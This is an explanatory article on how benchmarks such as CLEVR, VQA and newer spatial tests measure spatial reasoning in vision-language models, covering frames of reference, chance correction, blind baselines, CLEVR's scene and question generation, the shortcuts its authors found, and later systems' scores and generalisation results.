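# Evaluating spatial reasoning in vision-language models: what CLEVR, NLVR and natural-image benchmarks measure

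## What a spatial question asks of a model

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes images and text as input and produces text or a score for how well they match. Most researchers use "spatial reasoning" to mean a model's ability to judge spatial relations, such as whether one object is left of, behind or facing another object or the viewer. They measure this ability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of images and questions with known answers, and report the share of questions a model answers correctly. The usual format is visual question answering (VQA), in which the model answers a text question about an image. The questions often look trivial to a person, but the scores are hard to interpret because a model can answer correctly without working out where things are.

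### The parts of a VLM

Most current VLMs have three parts: an image encoder, a connector and a language model. *Vision Inference Former* (2026) describes this arrangement in the notation used here. The encoder turns the image into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), V = [v₁, …, v_N], each typically describing one small patch of the picture. The connector f, often a single matrix multiplication or a small neural network, maps these vectors into the format the language model uses for words, Zᵛ = f(V). The system then joins them to the question's vectors, Zᵗ, in one sequence, Z = [Zᵛ, Zᵗ]. The language model predicts its answer from that sequence one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

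*LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025), an open model, follows this pattern closely, with a vision encoder called RICE-ViT, a small projector as connector, and Alibaba's Qwen3 as the language model. Information about position has to pass from each component to the next. *Towards Efficient Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists preserving local spatial context among the requirements for a good connector. *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025) notes that some connectors also pool patches to shorten the sequence. This reduces computation but presumably loses some precision about where things are.

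An older kind of VLM scores how well a caption fits an image and does not write text. The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI presented in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) and trained on 400 million image-text pairs. To ask such a model a spatial question, a tester supplies two captions, "the cup is left of the plate" and "the cup is right of the plate", and checks which one scores higher.

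### From the photograph to the answer

Take a photograph of a laid table and the question "Is the cup left of the plate?" In the vocabulary of Lins and Schöner (2019), in *Computer mouse tracking reveals motor signatures in a cognitive task*, the cup is the target object, the plate is the reference object and "left of" is the spatial term. They describe an analysis by the psychologists Logan and Sadler of what people do with such a phrase. A person links each noun to a place in the scene, sets a frame of reference, lays a mental template over the reference object that marks better and worse positions for "left", and checks how well the target fits it. For a model the steps come to roughly this:

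1. Find both objects. A model that takes a sugar bowl for the cup is already lost.
2. Locate them, in the picture or in the room.
3. Choose a frame of reference, the viewpoint that fixes what "left" means.
4. Apply the relation. This includes deciding how far off a straight line still counts, for a cup that stands mostly behind the plate and slightly to its left.
5. Answer in the required form, which may be "yes", a letter or a number between two tags.

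A wrong answer can come from any of these, and the answer alone does not show which. To find out, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, examined the models' internal activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output. They gave a model a photograph and its mirror image with the same question, and copied some of the activations at a chosen layer from one run into the other. Copying the activations for the image patches changed the answer only in early layers. Copying those for the text had a growing effect in later layers, and copying only those for the words that name the objects had an effect in a narrow band of middle layers. The model seems to attach a location to the word for an object, such as "cup", and to work with the words from then on.

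Kang and colleagues used these stored locations to diagnose errors in two open models, LLaVA 1.5 and Llama 3.2. In both, wrong answers went with wrong stored locations, so the errors probably arose before the final, verbal stage. The researchers also blurred parts of the picture. On the items that LLaVA got wrong, blurring another part of the scene tended to have more effect than blurring the object in question, which suggests that its encoder had not found the object. Llama showed no such pattern, so its errors more likely arose in the transfer from image to text. The researchers call these conclusions preliminary, but they illustrate how two models can make the same mistake at different steps.

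A model may store an object's correct location without using it in its answer. Wang and Xu (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, artificially shifted the stored location of an object in ten open models. When the prompt asked for the letter only, the shift changed the chosen option, but only if it was made in middle or deep layers. When the prompt added "Let's think step by step", shifting the location at the object's name had almost no immediate effect in eight of the ten models. In some models the location still had an effect at a later point in the prompt, so the information was not lost. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports a larger gap between what a model stores and what it answers on a related task, counting the blocks of each colour in a small 3D object. A probe, a small model trained on the VLM's internal features, recovered all the counts for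 65.0% of the objects, while the VLM itself answered correctly for 3.0%.

The last step can also affect a model's score. In *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that xAI's Grok-4 scored about 20% on SpatialViz, a four-option test on which random choice gives 25%. Grok-4 tended to exceed the limit of 16,384 tokens while reasoning, and the evaluators counted the cut-off replies as wrong, so the score partly reflects verbosity, though how much is unknown.

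A model can also answer correctly without performing any of the five steps. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was given 522 visual tasks with the pictures and videos removed. One question was whether the musician closest to the left of the director could reach out and touch him without standing up. The model correctly replied that he could not, but it had no way of knowing the reason it gave, that the director was too far away. Over three attempts at each task, it passed 67 of the 522 at least once but only 4 every time, about what chance would produce on two-way questions. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* describes an even clearer case, in which one model scored 100% on a multiple-choice test with a fixed layout by always choosing the third option.

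### Whose left?

The meaning of a spatial word depends on the frame of reference. A relative, or viewer-centred, frame defines directions by the viewer's position, while an intrinsic, or object-centred, frame defines them by the reference object's own front and sides.

Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?*, illustrate this with a ball and a car. Suppose a photograph shows the car from the side, with its bonnet pointing left and the ball beyond it. The ball is behind the car from the camera's viewpoint and to the car's right from the car's own viewpoint. Both descriptions are true, so a model that answers "no" to "Is the ball behind the car?" may have made no perceptual error. English speakers usually mean the camera's viewpoint when they don't specify one. Lee and colleagues found that nine VLMs of the time also favoured the camera's viewpoint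 but adapted poorly when the question named another.

The cup and the plate are an easier case because neither has an obvious front, so only the viewer's frame applies. Languages still apply that frame differently. English speakers treat the near side of a ball as its front and keep their own left and right. Hausa speakers carry their own axes over unchanged, which puts the front on the far side. Tamil speakers turn the axes by 180 degrees, which puts the front on the near side and swaps left and right. Benchmark designers therefore have to pick a convention or allow several. *Visual Spatial Reasoning* (Liu, Emerson and Collier, 2022) counts a caption as true if it holds in either frame.

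### What a guess is worth

The chance level of a test is the accuracy expected from guessing, which is 50% on balanced true/false items and 25% on items with four options. Raw accuracies on the two kinds of test are therefore not comparable, but a simple correction puts them on one scale.

Suppose a model really solves a share k of the items and picks at random on the rest, where it succeeds at the chance level r. Its accuracy a is then

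a = k + (1 − k) × r.

Subtracting r from both sides gives a − r = k × (1 − r), and so

k = (a − r) / (1 − r).

Chance-corrected accuracy is a model's gain over guessing divided by the largest possible gain. A score of 60% on balanced true/false items gives (0.60 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.20, while the same score on four-option items gives (0.60 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 0.47. Zero means the model did no better than guessing, and a negative value means it did worse.

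*SITE* (2025), a spatial benchmark whose questions have different numbers of options, uses this correction with r as the chance score averaged over all questions. *Spatial-IQ* (2026) uses it to compare three-, four- and five-option questions. Cai and colleagues applied it to the multiple-choice questions in eight spatial benchmarks. On MMSI, a four-option test about relations across several images, OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 40.1% of the questions correctly, for a corrected score of 0.20. The human score of 97.2% becomes 0.96. Grok-4's truncated result on SpatialViz becomes −0.07.

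The correction has limits. It divides every difference by (1 − r), so a three-point gap between two models on true/false items grows to six, and any noise in the gap also doubles. It also assumes that a model without the answer picks evenly among the options, which fails badly when one answer is much more common than the others. One yes/no task in *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* asks whether an object has a column taller than a given height, and always giving the more common answer scores 77.0%. Corrected against a chance level of 50%, that constant answer would score 0.54 without any perception. The best model's 90.0% is 40 points above chance but only 13 above the constant answer, so the constant answer is a useful second baseline.

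A benchmark can also make guessing unlikely to succeed. *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (2025) splits a five-option question into five yes/no questions and gives credit only if the model answers all five correctly. This lowers the chance level from 20% to 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

### What the text gives away

Chance level accounts only for random guessing, but the text of a question often contains hints. A blind baseline is a system that answers without the image, and its score shows how well the questions can be answered from the text alone. *SAW-Bench* (2026), for instance, includes a language model with no visual input for this purpose. Blind scores can be high. In *HumanVQA* (2026), models answered 960 questions with and without the picture. Accuracy was 57–94% with it and 49–60% without it, so the lowest score with the picture falls within the range of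 scores without it. *MMGist* (2026) found a text-only accuracy of 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams.

A shortcut is a cue that yields the right answer without the reasoning that the question's author meant to test. If the cup stands to the right of the plate in most photographs of a collection, a model can usually answer "Is the cup to the left of the plate?" correctly by saying "no". A blind baseline, which receives the question without the image, will detect this shortcut but not one that relies on the image itself. Kang and colleagues found that shifting an object's stored position up or down in LLaVA also shifted the model's answers about front and behind. A model that confuses height in the picture with depth will often be right, because things further away on a floor or a table tend to appear higher up.

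How much a shortcut matters depends on whether the model was trained on the benchmark. In trained testing, researchers train the model on some of the benchmark's examples and test it on others. In zero-shot testing, the model gets no such training. Training on 800 examples raised one model's accuracy on the block-counting task from 3.0% to 68.6%. But training teaches a model the question-writer's habits as well as skills. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) describes a blind model that was trained on the text of some test questions and scored on others. It gained 17.9 points over its zero-shot score on VSI-Bench and 13.1 on CV-Bench, two benchmarks with template-written spatial questions. A fair comparison for a trained model is therefore a blind baseline with the same training.

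Researchers learned most of this from the first large VQA dataset. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) documented its biases. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions that began "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those that began "How many". The question-writers could see the picture, so they tended to ask about a clock tower only when there was one, and answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" was right 87% of the time. *Yin and Yang* (2015) had already tried a baseline that gave the most common answer for each opening of up to four words and ignored everything else. In Goyal and colleagues' tests, a model that saw only the question scored 48.21%, against 60.36% for the best model with images. They then paired almost every question with a second, similar image that had a different answer. When tested on the paired data without retraining,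 the question-only model fell to 41.40% and the best model to 54.22%.

Models could answer many questions in the early datasets from the text alone, so a good score was weak evidence that a model had used the image. Balancing the answers helped, but questions about everyday photographs still mixed recognition, common knowledge and reasoning. Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016) instead built the scenes and questions in *CLEVR* from scratch.

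## How CLEVR builds its scenes and questions, and the shortcuts its authors found

CLEVR consists of 100,000 computer-generated images of simple solids and roughly a million program-generated questions about them. The name stands for Compositional Language and Elementary Visual Reasoning, and alludes to Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people watching. Johnson and colleagues suspected that visual question answering (VQA) models might be succeeding in a similar way, and built the dataset to test this.

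The CLEVR team generated every scene and question, so they knew where each object stood and which steps led from each question to its answer. That let them remove many shortcuts in advance and look afterwards for the ones they had missed. They did not treat a high score as a goal in itself, because a program hand-written for CLEVR's limited scenes might score well and be useless anywhere else.

### The scenes

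Every object is a cube, sphere or cylinder, either large or small, made of shiny metal or matte rubber, in one of eight colours. This gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 8 = 96 kinds of object. Each scene has between three and ten objects on a bare ground plane. The generator picks their kinds and positions at random, shifts the camera and lamps slightly, and passes the scene to Blender, a 3D graphics program, which draws the picture.

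The generator places objects one at a time, according to *CLEVR Image Generation*, the team's documentation for this code. Each new object must be a minimum distance from every other object, and also a minimum amount to the left or right of it and in front of or behind it. If the generator cannot find room for an object after a set number of attempts, it deletes all the objects and starts again. Once all the objects are placed, it draws the scene again with each object in a different flat colour and counts pixels to check that at least 100 pixels of every object are visible.

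These rules remove some of the difficulties found in photographs. The objects are easy to recognise, none is completely hidden, and it is always clear which of two objects is further left. Common knowledge doesn't help a model answer the questions, because a cube is as likely to be purple as grey.

For each picture, the generator also saves a scene graph, which lists the objects with their attributes, positions and relations. A program that reads the scene graph has what Johnson and colleagues call "perfect sight".

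### What "behind" means

CLEVR has four spatial relations: left, right, in front and behind. In ordinary speech these words depend on viewpoint and context, and Johnson and colleagues found it difficult to generate questions that respected this. They settled for a geometric definition. The camera looks down on the scene at an angle, so its viewing direction points partly forwards and partly into the ground. Projecting that direction onto the ground plane removes the downward part and leaves a horizontal arrow, b, that points away from the viewer. An object at ground position p is behind an object at position q if it lies further along the arrow:

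b · p > b · q.

"In front" is the reverse, and left and right work the same way along the sideways direction.

Under this definition, one object in every pair is behind the other, and one is left of the other. A cylinder far to the right of a cube and slightly further back is "behind" the cube just as much as one directly at its back. CLEVR's relations do not depend on distance, and they do not have the better and worse positions that Logan and Sadler describe.

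The definition also leaves out relations such as "on", "inside", "above", "between", "near" and "facing". Cubes, spheres and cylinders have no fronts, so the intrinsic frame of reference never comes up and a model never has to choose a viewpoint. Because all the objects stand on one flat surface seen from above, the confusion of height with depth that Kang and colleagues found in LLaVA does little to lower a model's score on CLEVR.

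Once the objects in a CLEVR image have been found, computing a single spatial relation is easy and takes little geometry. Eiter, Higuera and colleagues (2022) showed this in *A Neuro-Symbolic ASP Pipeline for Visual Question Answering* with a system built from an object detector and hand-written logic rules. The detector draws a rectangle around each object. The rule for "left" compares one horizontal coordinate of two rectangles, and the rules for the other three relations are analogous. The researchers supplied the steps of each question in machine-readable form, so the system did not have to understand English. With a well-trained detector, it answered about 97% of 15,000 questions correctly. The questions are hard mostly because they require combining several steps.

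### Running a question as a program

Each question comes with a functional program, a chain of simple operations that a computer can run on the scene graph. Some operations filter a set of objects by size, colour, material or shape. `unique` checks that exactly one object is left and passes it on, while `relate` returns all the objects in a given relation to it. Other operations count the objects in a set, test whether a set is empty, read off an attribute or compare two values.

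Take a scene with four objects in a row. From left to right they are a red cube, a yellow sphere, a blue cube and a green cylinder. The question is one of Johnson and colleagues' own examples, "What color is the cube to the right of the yellow sphere?" Its program runs like this:

| Step | Function | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `scene` | all four objects |
| 2 | `filter_color` (yellow) | yellow sphere |
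| 3 | `filter_shape` (sphere) | yellow sphere |
| 4 | `unique` | yellow sphere, as a single object |
| 5 | `relate` (right) | blue cube, green cylinder |
| 6 | `filter_shape` (cube) | blue cube |
| 7 | `unique` | blue cube, as a single object |
| 8 | `query_color` | blue |

The size of a question is the number of functions in its program, which is eight in this example. "The ball has what size?" has size four. A question of size 20 asks whether any big cyan metal cubes are to the left of a certain brown block. The reader must use a cyan block to identify a small cylinder, then use the cylinder to identify the brown block.

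Programs can also branch. To count the cylinders that are both in front of one object and left of another, the program finds the two sets separately and counts the cylinders that are in both. Questions can also use a nonspatial relation, such as referring to the cube that is "the same size as" the sphere.

The last function in the program determines the question's type. About 36% of the questions ask for an attribute, 24% for a count and 13% whether something exists. Another 16% ask whether two objects share an attribute, and 8% compare two numbers. Most CLEVR questions can contain spatial relations, but none has a spatial relation as its answer. CLEVR tests "left" indirectly, for example by asking for the colour of the cube left of the sphere rather than whether the cube is left of the sphere.

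### From template to question

The questions belong to 90 families. Each family has one program template and, on average, four wordings, some of which crowd workers contributed. *CLEVR Question Generation*, part of the team's documentation, gives an example with nine blanks: a size, colour, material and shape for each of two objects, and a relation between them. The program returns the size of one of the objects, and the question has six possible wordings, such as "How big is the …" and "There is a …; what size is it?" Blanks can stay empty, so the generator may describe an object as "the thing" or "the small red metal cube". It also swaps in synonyms at random, such as "ball" for "sphere" or "shiny" for "metal".

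Some templates have constraints that prevent a question from giving away its answer. A question that asks for an object's size can't also state that size, or the generator could ask, "What size is the big thing left of the sphere?" Questions that compare two numbers must refer to two different sets of objects, so the generator can't ask whether there are as many spheres as balls.

Two other kinds of bad question depend on the scene. "What color is the cube to the right of the sphere?" is ill-posed if several cubes are right of the sphere, because it has no single answer. It is degenerate if the scene contains only one cube, because the reader can ignore the sphere. There are too many ways to fill up to 19 blanks for the generator to try them all and reject the bad ones. Instead, it fills the blanks one by one, runs the unfinished program on the scene graph and abandons any choice that cannot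 lead to a good question. If the scene has no sphere, for instance, it skips questions about what is to the right of one.

The last safeguard is rejection sampling, which discards otherwise good questions whose answers have become too common. Johnson posted a version of the generation script, with the exact rules, on GitHub under the user name jcjohnson. The script tallies answers for each template and drops a new question if its answer is already more than 10% ahead of the second most common answer, or more than five times as frequent as the median one. The first rule keeps the answers to yes/no questions nearly level. Counts from zero to ten are harder to even out because few scenes contain nine objects that fit a description, and the rules allow several small numbers to stay well ahead of the large ones.

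The same script is less strict about degenerate questions than the published description. When a template combines a relation with a description, about a tenth of the options it draws from may be relations that narrow nothing down. A different version of the script may have produced the released dataset. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), whose successor dataset *Super-CLEVR* replaces the solids with toy-like vehicles, say the original questions have no redundant relations but can have redundant attributes. For example, a question may mention "the large red cube" in a scene with only one cube.

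Li and colleagues trained mDETR, a network that learns to find the objects a text mentions, on questions with as much redundant description as possible. It scored 90.4% on new questions of the same kind and 66.3% when they removed the redundancy. A system that translates each question into a program and runs it scored 92.8% with the redundancy and 92.7% without it. The shorter questions still identified every object they needed to, so mDETR had evidently come to depend on the extra words.

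### What the 2016 systems scored

Johnson and colleagues split the data into 70,000 pictures for training, 15,000 for validation and 15,000 for testing, with about ten questions per picture. Roughly 12% of the test questions occur word for word in the training set, but with other pictures, so memorising their answers would help little. They tested six systems, two of which ignore the picture. "Q-type mode" always gives the most common training answer for the type of question. The LSTM, a network that reads the question one word at a time, learns whatever the wording reveals about the answer. It is a blind baseline with the same training as the full models.

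The other four add image features from a network trained to classify photographs. Three of them receive a single list of numbers averaged over the whole picture, which presumably contains little information about where anything is. The strongest, CNN+LSTM+SA, receives a 14 × 14 grid of features and uses spatial attention, a learned weighting that picks out parts of the grid according to the question. For comparison, the researchers asked crowd workers 5,500 test questions and took the majority answer from three workers for each.

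These are the accuracies in per cent that Johnson and colleagues obtained for both blind systems, one of the three averaged-image systems, the attention model and people:

| Question | Q-type mode | LSTM (blind) | CNN+LSTM | CNN+LSTM+SA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 41.8 | 46.8 | 52.3 | 68.5 | 92.6 |
| Existence | 50.2 | 61.1 | 65.2 | 71.1 | 96.6 |
| Counting | 34.6 | 41.7 | 43.7 | 52.2 | 86.7 |
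| Equal numbers? | 51 | 63 | 57 | 60 | 79 |
| Fewer? | 52 | 73 | 72 | 82 | 87 |
| More? | 50 | 71 | 69 | 74 | 91 |
| Which size? | 50 | 50 | 59 | 87 | 97 |
| Which colour? | 12 | 13 | 32 | 81 | 95 |
| Which material? | 49 | 51 | 58 | 88 | 94 |
| Which shape? | 33 | 33 | 48 | 85 | 94 |

The balancing worked for questions about a single attribute. There are eight colours, so guessing gives 12.5%, and the LSTM got 13% on colour questions. The attention model got 81%, so it must be using the picture.

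Balancing the answers worked less well for other question types. On existence questions the LSTM reached 61.1%, although "yes" and "no" were equally common. Johnson and colleagues suspect that it used the length of the description as a cue. Almost any scene contains something metal, while many contain no small purple metal cylinder, so a long description makes "no" more likely. Balancing the answers within each family doesn't prevent this, because one family can produce both long and short descriptions. The same cue would help with comparisons of number. If the question is whether there are fewer small purple metal cylinders than cubes, "yes" is the likely answer even without the image, and the LSTM was right on 73% of the "fewer" questions. On counting it reached 41.7%, partly because small numbers were still common answers despite the sampling.

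The LSTM, which doesn't see the image, provides a baseline for judging the other scores. An accuracy of 52.2% on counting is only about ten points above that baseline, though it seems respectable for a question with eleven possible answers. Overall, the attention model closes 47% of the gap between the LSTM's accuracy and that of people. On "equal" questions, no system that saw the image beat the LSTM.

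All six systems scored about 50%, the chance level, on questions that compare an attribute of two objects, such as whether the cube is the same size as the sphere. The attention model identified the size of a single object correctly 87% of the time, so errors in recognizing size cannot explain its score. If it had identified each object's size independently with that accuracy and compared the results, it would have answered correctly whenever both sizes were right or both were wrong, which is about 77% of cases (0.87² + 0.13²). Johnson and colleagues concluded that the model could not attend to two objects at once, or keep the first in memory while attending to the second.

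Other results fit this explanation. When the attention model had to name an attribute of an object, it scored 92% if the question contained two spatial relations in sequence, but 74% if the two relations had to be worked out separately and then combined. A reference such as "the same size as the sphere" (78%) was also harder than one spatial relation (93%).

Several systems soon reached near-perfect accuracy on CLEVR, according to *CLEVR-Ref+* (2019), which introduced a variant of the dataset in which a model has to locate objects.

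### Long questions with short answers

Johnson and colleagues found no relation between length and accuracy for questions about attributes, even though each additional function in a question is another chance to go wrong. This is because a reader can answer many long questions correctly while skipping part of them.

The CLEVR paper's worked example is a scene with three objects, a small brown cube at the front, a grey cylinder further back, and a large brown cube at the back. The question is "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" The full program has seven functions. It finds the cylinder, selects the only object behind it, the large cube, and returns "brown".

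To see how much of this is necessary, they cut pieces off the program, beginning with the innermost function, and fed the remainder the whole scene instead. A shortened question may refer to several objects at once, so they relaxed the rules. `unique` now passes on any number of objects, and each later function applies to all of them. If the objects have different colours, the answer is a set of colours. The cuts go as follows:

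1. Without the step that picks out the cylinder, the program looks for cubes behind anything at all. The large cube and the cylinder are each behind something, only one of them is a cube, and the answer is still brown.
2. Removing the inner `unique` changes nothing, since under the relaxed rules it no longer does anything.
3. Without `relate`, the program takes every cube in the scene. There are two, but both are brown, so the answer stays the same.
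4. Without the remaining shape filter, the program takes all three objects and returns brown and grey. This cut goes too far.

The third cut leaves "What color is the cube?", which is the effective question. Its program has four functions, so the original question has an effective size of four, compared with an actual size of seven. The effective question is the smallest program that such cuts can produce that still gives the original answer for that picture. The same question can have a different effective size in another scene. If the small cube had been green, the third cut would have changed the answer to brown and green, and the effective size would have been five.

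The original question is not degenerate, because the scene has two cubes and a reader needs the cylinder to know which one is meant. But the answer is the same for both cubes, which will happen often with attributes that have few values. Two cubes have the same material half the time, so a model that doesn't use the relation and reports the material of one cube at random is right in 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75% of cases. For colour the figure is 1/8 + 7/8 × 1/2, or about 56%. A model can therefore score in this range without understanding the relation.

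When Johnson and colleagues sorted the questions by effective size, the accuracy of all models fell as the size increased. They analysed questions with a same-attribute relation separately and found the same decline, even though accuracy on these held steady or rose with actual size. They took the decline as evidence that the models struggled with long chains of reasoning. The number of steps in a question is a poor guide to the number a model needs to answer it. A test-maker can find the number needed only by comparing each question with its picture, which a computer can do automatically in CLEVR.

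### The absolute-position shortcut

Removing steps from a question's program can reveal which steps a model can skip, but not which ones it can replace with something easier. The attention model scored 93% on questions that asked for an object's attribute and used one spatial relation, against 37% for the blind LSTM. But if "the purple cube in front of the yellow metal sphere" is the only purple cube in the lower half of the picture, a model can find it by treating "in front" as "near the bottom", without looking for the sphere.

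To test whether absolute position was enough to answer a question, Johnson and colleagues changed the meaning of `relate`. Normally the function takes a reference object and returns everything on the stated side of it. The altered version ignores the reference object and returns everything in the corresponding half of the picture, such as the right half for "right" or the bottom half for "in front". They ran every question's program with both versions. If the answer stayed the same, they excluded the question from a second round of analysis.

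If the middle of the picture falls between the yellow sphere and the blue cube in the four-object scene above, the altered `relate` returns the blue cube and the green cylinder, just as the real one does. The answer is "blue" either way, so the question is excluded. If all four objects are further left, with only the green cylinder in the right half, the altered program finds no cube there and fails, so the question stays in.

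The shortcut works often because of the way the objects are distributed. *CURI* (2020), a benchmark that reuses CLEVR's rendering code, notes that the code draws positions evenly from a square on the ground. In the finished pictures the objects are somewhat concentrated towards the centre. Assume only that two objects, A and B, land independently and are equally likely to be in either half. There are then four equally likely arrangements:

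- A in the right half and B in the left: A is always right of B.
- A in the left half and B in the right: A is never right of B.
- Both in the right half: A is right of B half the time.
- Both in the left half: likewise half the time.

A is right of B in 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/2 of all cases, and in 3/8 of all cases A is both right of B and in the right half of the picture. So an object that is right of another is in the right half three times out of four. CLEVR's minimum gaps change these figures slightly, but the cue is still strong, and balancing "left" against "right" would not remove it.

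Without the excluded questions, the attention model did significantly worse at naming attributes. Johnson and colleagues plot this drop against the number of relations in the question but give no percentages. No model beat the blind LSTM on counting questions or the constant answer of Q-type mode on existence questions. Before the exclusion, the attention model had scored 55% on counting questions with one spatial relation and 72% on existence questions, against 50% and 66% for the LSTM. That small advantage seems to have depended on questions that absolute position could solve. The researchers concluded that the models had not learned what the spatial words mean and were relying on position in the picture.

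The remaining questions are probably also visually harder. The two versions of `relate` disagree only about objects between the reference object and the middle of the picture, and sometimes about the reference object itself, so the questions that survive the exclusion depend on objects that tend to be close to the reference object. A model that compared positions properly but located objects imprecisely would also lose accuracy on them. Comparing questions with equal gaps between the objects would separate the two explanations, but the published analysis does not do this. Imprecise location explains the counting and existence results less well, since a model with even a rough sense of relative position should have done better than a system that never saw the picture.

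It is still uncertain whether current VLMs use the shortcut. In *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) altered the position code, the numbers that tell a model's image encoder which row and column each patch of the picture comes from. They reversed the columns without changing the pixels. Three open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-4B and InternVL3-2B, then gave the answer they would have given for a mirrored picture on 84% to 93% of the left-right questions in CV-Bench. The position code therefore largely determines the answer. But mirroring swaps both the order of two objects and the halves they are in, so a model could produce this result by using either one.

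A second analysis comes closer to separating them. Cui and colleagues shuffled the columns at random, and shuffles that reversed the order of the two objects changed the models' answers more often than shuffles that preserved it, by 19 to 31 percentage points. This suggests that the models take the order into account, but it isn't conclusive, because a shuffle that reverses the order often moves an object into the other half as well, and shuffles that kept the order also changed many answers.

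The remaining errors seem to resemble those seen in 2016. In most of them, the model gives the same relation when the question swaps the two objects. For example, it outputs both that the cup is left of the plate and that the plate is left of the cup. A model that determines left and right by which half of the picture an object is in would make this mistake when both objects are on the left side. So would a model that fails to locate one of the objects or mixes up which one is the reference object, and Cui and colleagues do not rule out these possibilities.

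## What near-perfect CLEVR scores did and did not show

In December 2016 the best system answered 68.5% of CLEVR's questions correctly. By October 2018 the best system answered 99.8%, compared with 92.6% for crowd workers. Most of the new systems lost much of their accuracy on follow-up tests that kept CLEVR's simple scenes but changed the colours of the objects, the wording of the questions or the way familiar phrases were combined.

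### Four systems that solved it

All four systems below learned from CLEVR's roughly 700,000 training questions and their answers. They differed in what else their designers supplied.

*Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues, 2017) introduced a two-part system, usually known as IEP. A program generator translates the question into a functional program. An execution engine then assembles a neural network from small modules, one per function, and runs it on the image. The researchers fixed the list of functions, but each module had to learn what its function does. IEP scored 96.9% when trained with the true programs for all 700,000 questions, 95.4% with 18,000 programs, and 88.6% with 9,000.

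*FiLM* (Perez, Strub and colleagues, 2017) scored 97.7% on CLEVR without using programs. Its network turns the picture into feature maps, which are grids of numbers that each record where some visual pattern occurs. It then uses the question to compute a scale γ and a shift β for each map F, and replaces F with γF + β. This lets the network amplify some maps and suppress others depending on the question.

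*Compositional Attention Networks for Machine Reasoning* (Hudson and Manning, 2018) introduced MAC, a model that also learned without programs and scored 98.9% on CLEVR. In each of twelve steps, MAC picks out some words of the question, uses them to pick out regions of the picture, and adds what it finds to a memory.

*Neural-Symbolic VQA* (Yi, Wu and colleagues, 2018) describes a system, NS-VQA, that separates perception from reasoning. One network converts the picture into a list of objects with attributes and 3D coordinates, another converts the question into a program, and hand-written Python code runs the program on the list. That code defines "left", as in Eiter and colleagues' later system.

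These are the accuracies in per cent:

| System | Supplied besides questions and answers | Counting | Comparing numbers | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 86.7 | 86.5 | 92.6 |
| IEP | 700,000 programs | 92.7 | 98.7 | 96.9 |
| FiLM | no programs | 94.3 | 96.8 | 97.7 |
| MAC | no programs | 97.1 | 99.1 | 98.9 |
| NS-VQA | 270 programs, 4,000 annotated images | 99.7 | 99.9 | 99.8 |

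The systems' lead over people is widest on counting and comparing numbers, so a large part of that lead may come from counting more accurately. On existence questions, where people scored 96.6%, MAC was only about three points ahead.

### What a score of 99% rules out

A near-perfect score is stronger evidence against shortcuts than a middling one. Suppose a shortcut, such as using absolute position, fails on some share of the questions. Even if all of a system's errors fall on those questions, its error rate there is at most its overall error rate divided by that share. MAC got about 1.1% of all questions wrong, so if absolute position failed on only a tenth of them, MAC would still have answered at least 89% of that tenth correctly. The 2016 attention model's error rate of 31.5% is too high to give a useful bound. MAC and NS-VQA therefore did more than check which half of the picture an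 object was in, unless the questions that defeat this shortcut are very rare.

The bound covers only answers, and a system can reach the right answer by the wrong steps. Yi and colleagues found that IEP, when trained with 9,000 programs, recovered only about half of the true ones. Some of its programs were long and wrong but still led to the correct answer. This is to be expected, because many CLEVR questions have a smaller effective size than actual size. The recovery figure may overstate the problem a little, because two different programs can be equivalent.

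One FiLM experiment also suggests that a model may not need to compare two objects to judge a relation. Perez and colleagues removed the maps that supply coordinates and trained a version that could not pass information between image positions before the final pooling step, yet it still scored 95.3%. They concluded that a single position in the pretrained image features contains enough spatial information for most questions. Each position draws on a wide area of the picture, so it may already reflect the surrounding objects.

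Later work also weakened the 2016 conclusion that the attention model could not attend to two objects at once. In 2017 Johnson and colleagues rebuilt the model with a linear final stage, and it scored 50–56% on questions that compare an attribute of two objects. Replacing that stage with a small neural network raised the scores to 70–72%, so at least part of the weakness was in how the model used the information it had attended to.

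### CoGenT: the same shapes in other colours

The CLEVR paper included the Compositional Generalization Test (CoGenT), which tests models on new combinations of shape and colour. It splits the eight colours into two palettes, one of grey, blue, brown and yellow and the other of red, green, purple and cyan. In Condition A, all cubes have colours from the first palette and all cylinders have colours from the second. Condition B reverses this. Spheres can have any colour in both. Researchers train a model on A and test it on both A and B, so the training data includes red objects and cubes but no red cubes.

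In tests by Johnson and colleagues, the 2016 attention model's accuracy on the colour of cubes and cylinders fell from 85% on A to 51% on B. Each model's accuracy on the colour of spheres, which had not changed, was about the same in both conditions. The attention model's accuracy on the material of cubes and cylinders fell only from 90% to 81%. Its training data included metal cubes and red metal objects, which apparently helped it to recognise the metal of a red cube. The cube's colour was harder to recognise because colour and shape had been correlated in training.

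The later systems all did much better on A, but the colour swap still lowered their accuracy. The next table gives their accuracy on all questions before and after further training on a small amount of data from B. The attention model in the table is the version with the improved final stage.

| System | A | B | A after training on B | B after training on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention model | 80.3 | 68.7 | 75.7 | 75.8 |
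| IEP | 96.6 | 73.7 | 76.1 | 92.7 |
| FiLM | 98.3 | 75.6 | 80.8 | 96.9 |
| NS-VQA | 99.8 | 63.9 | 64.9 | 98.9 |

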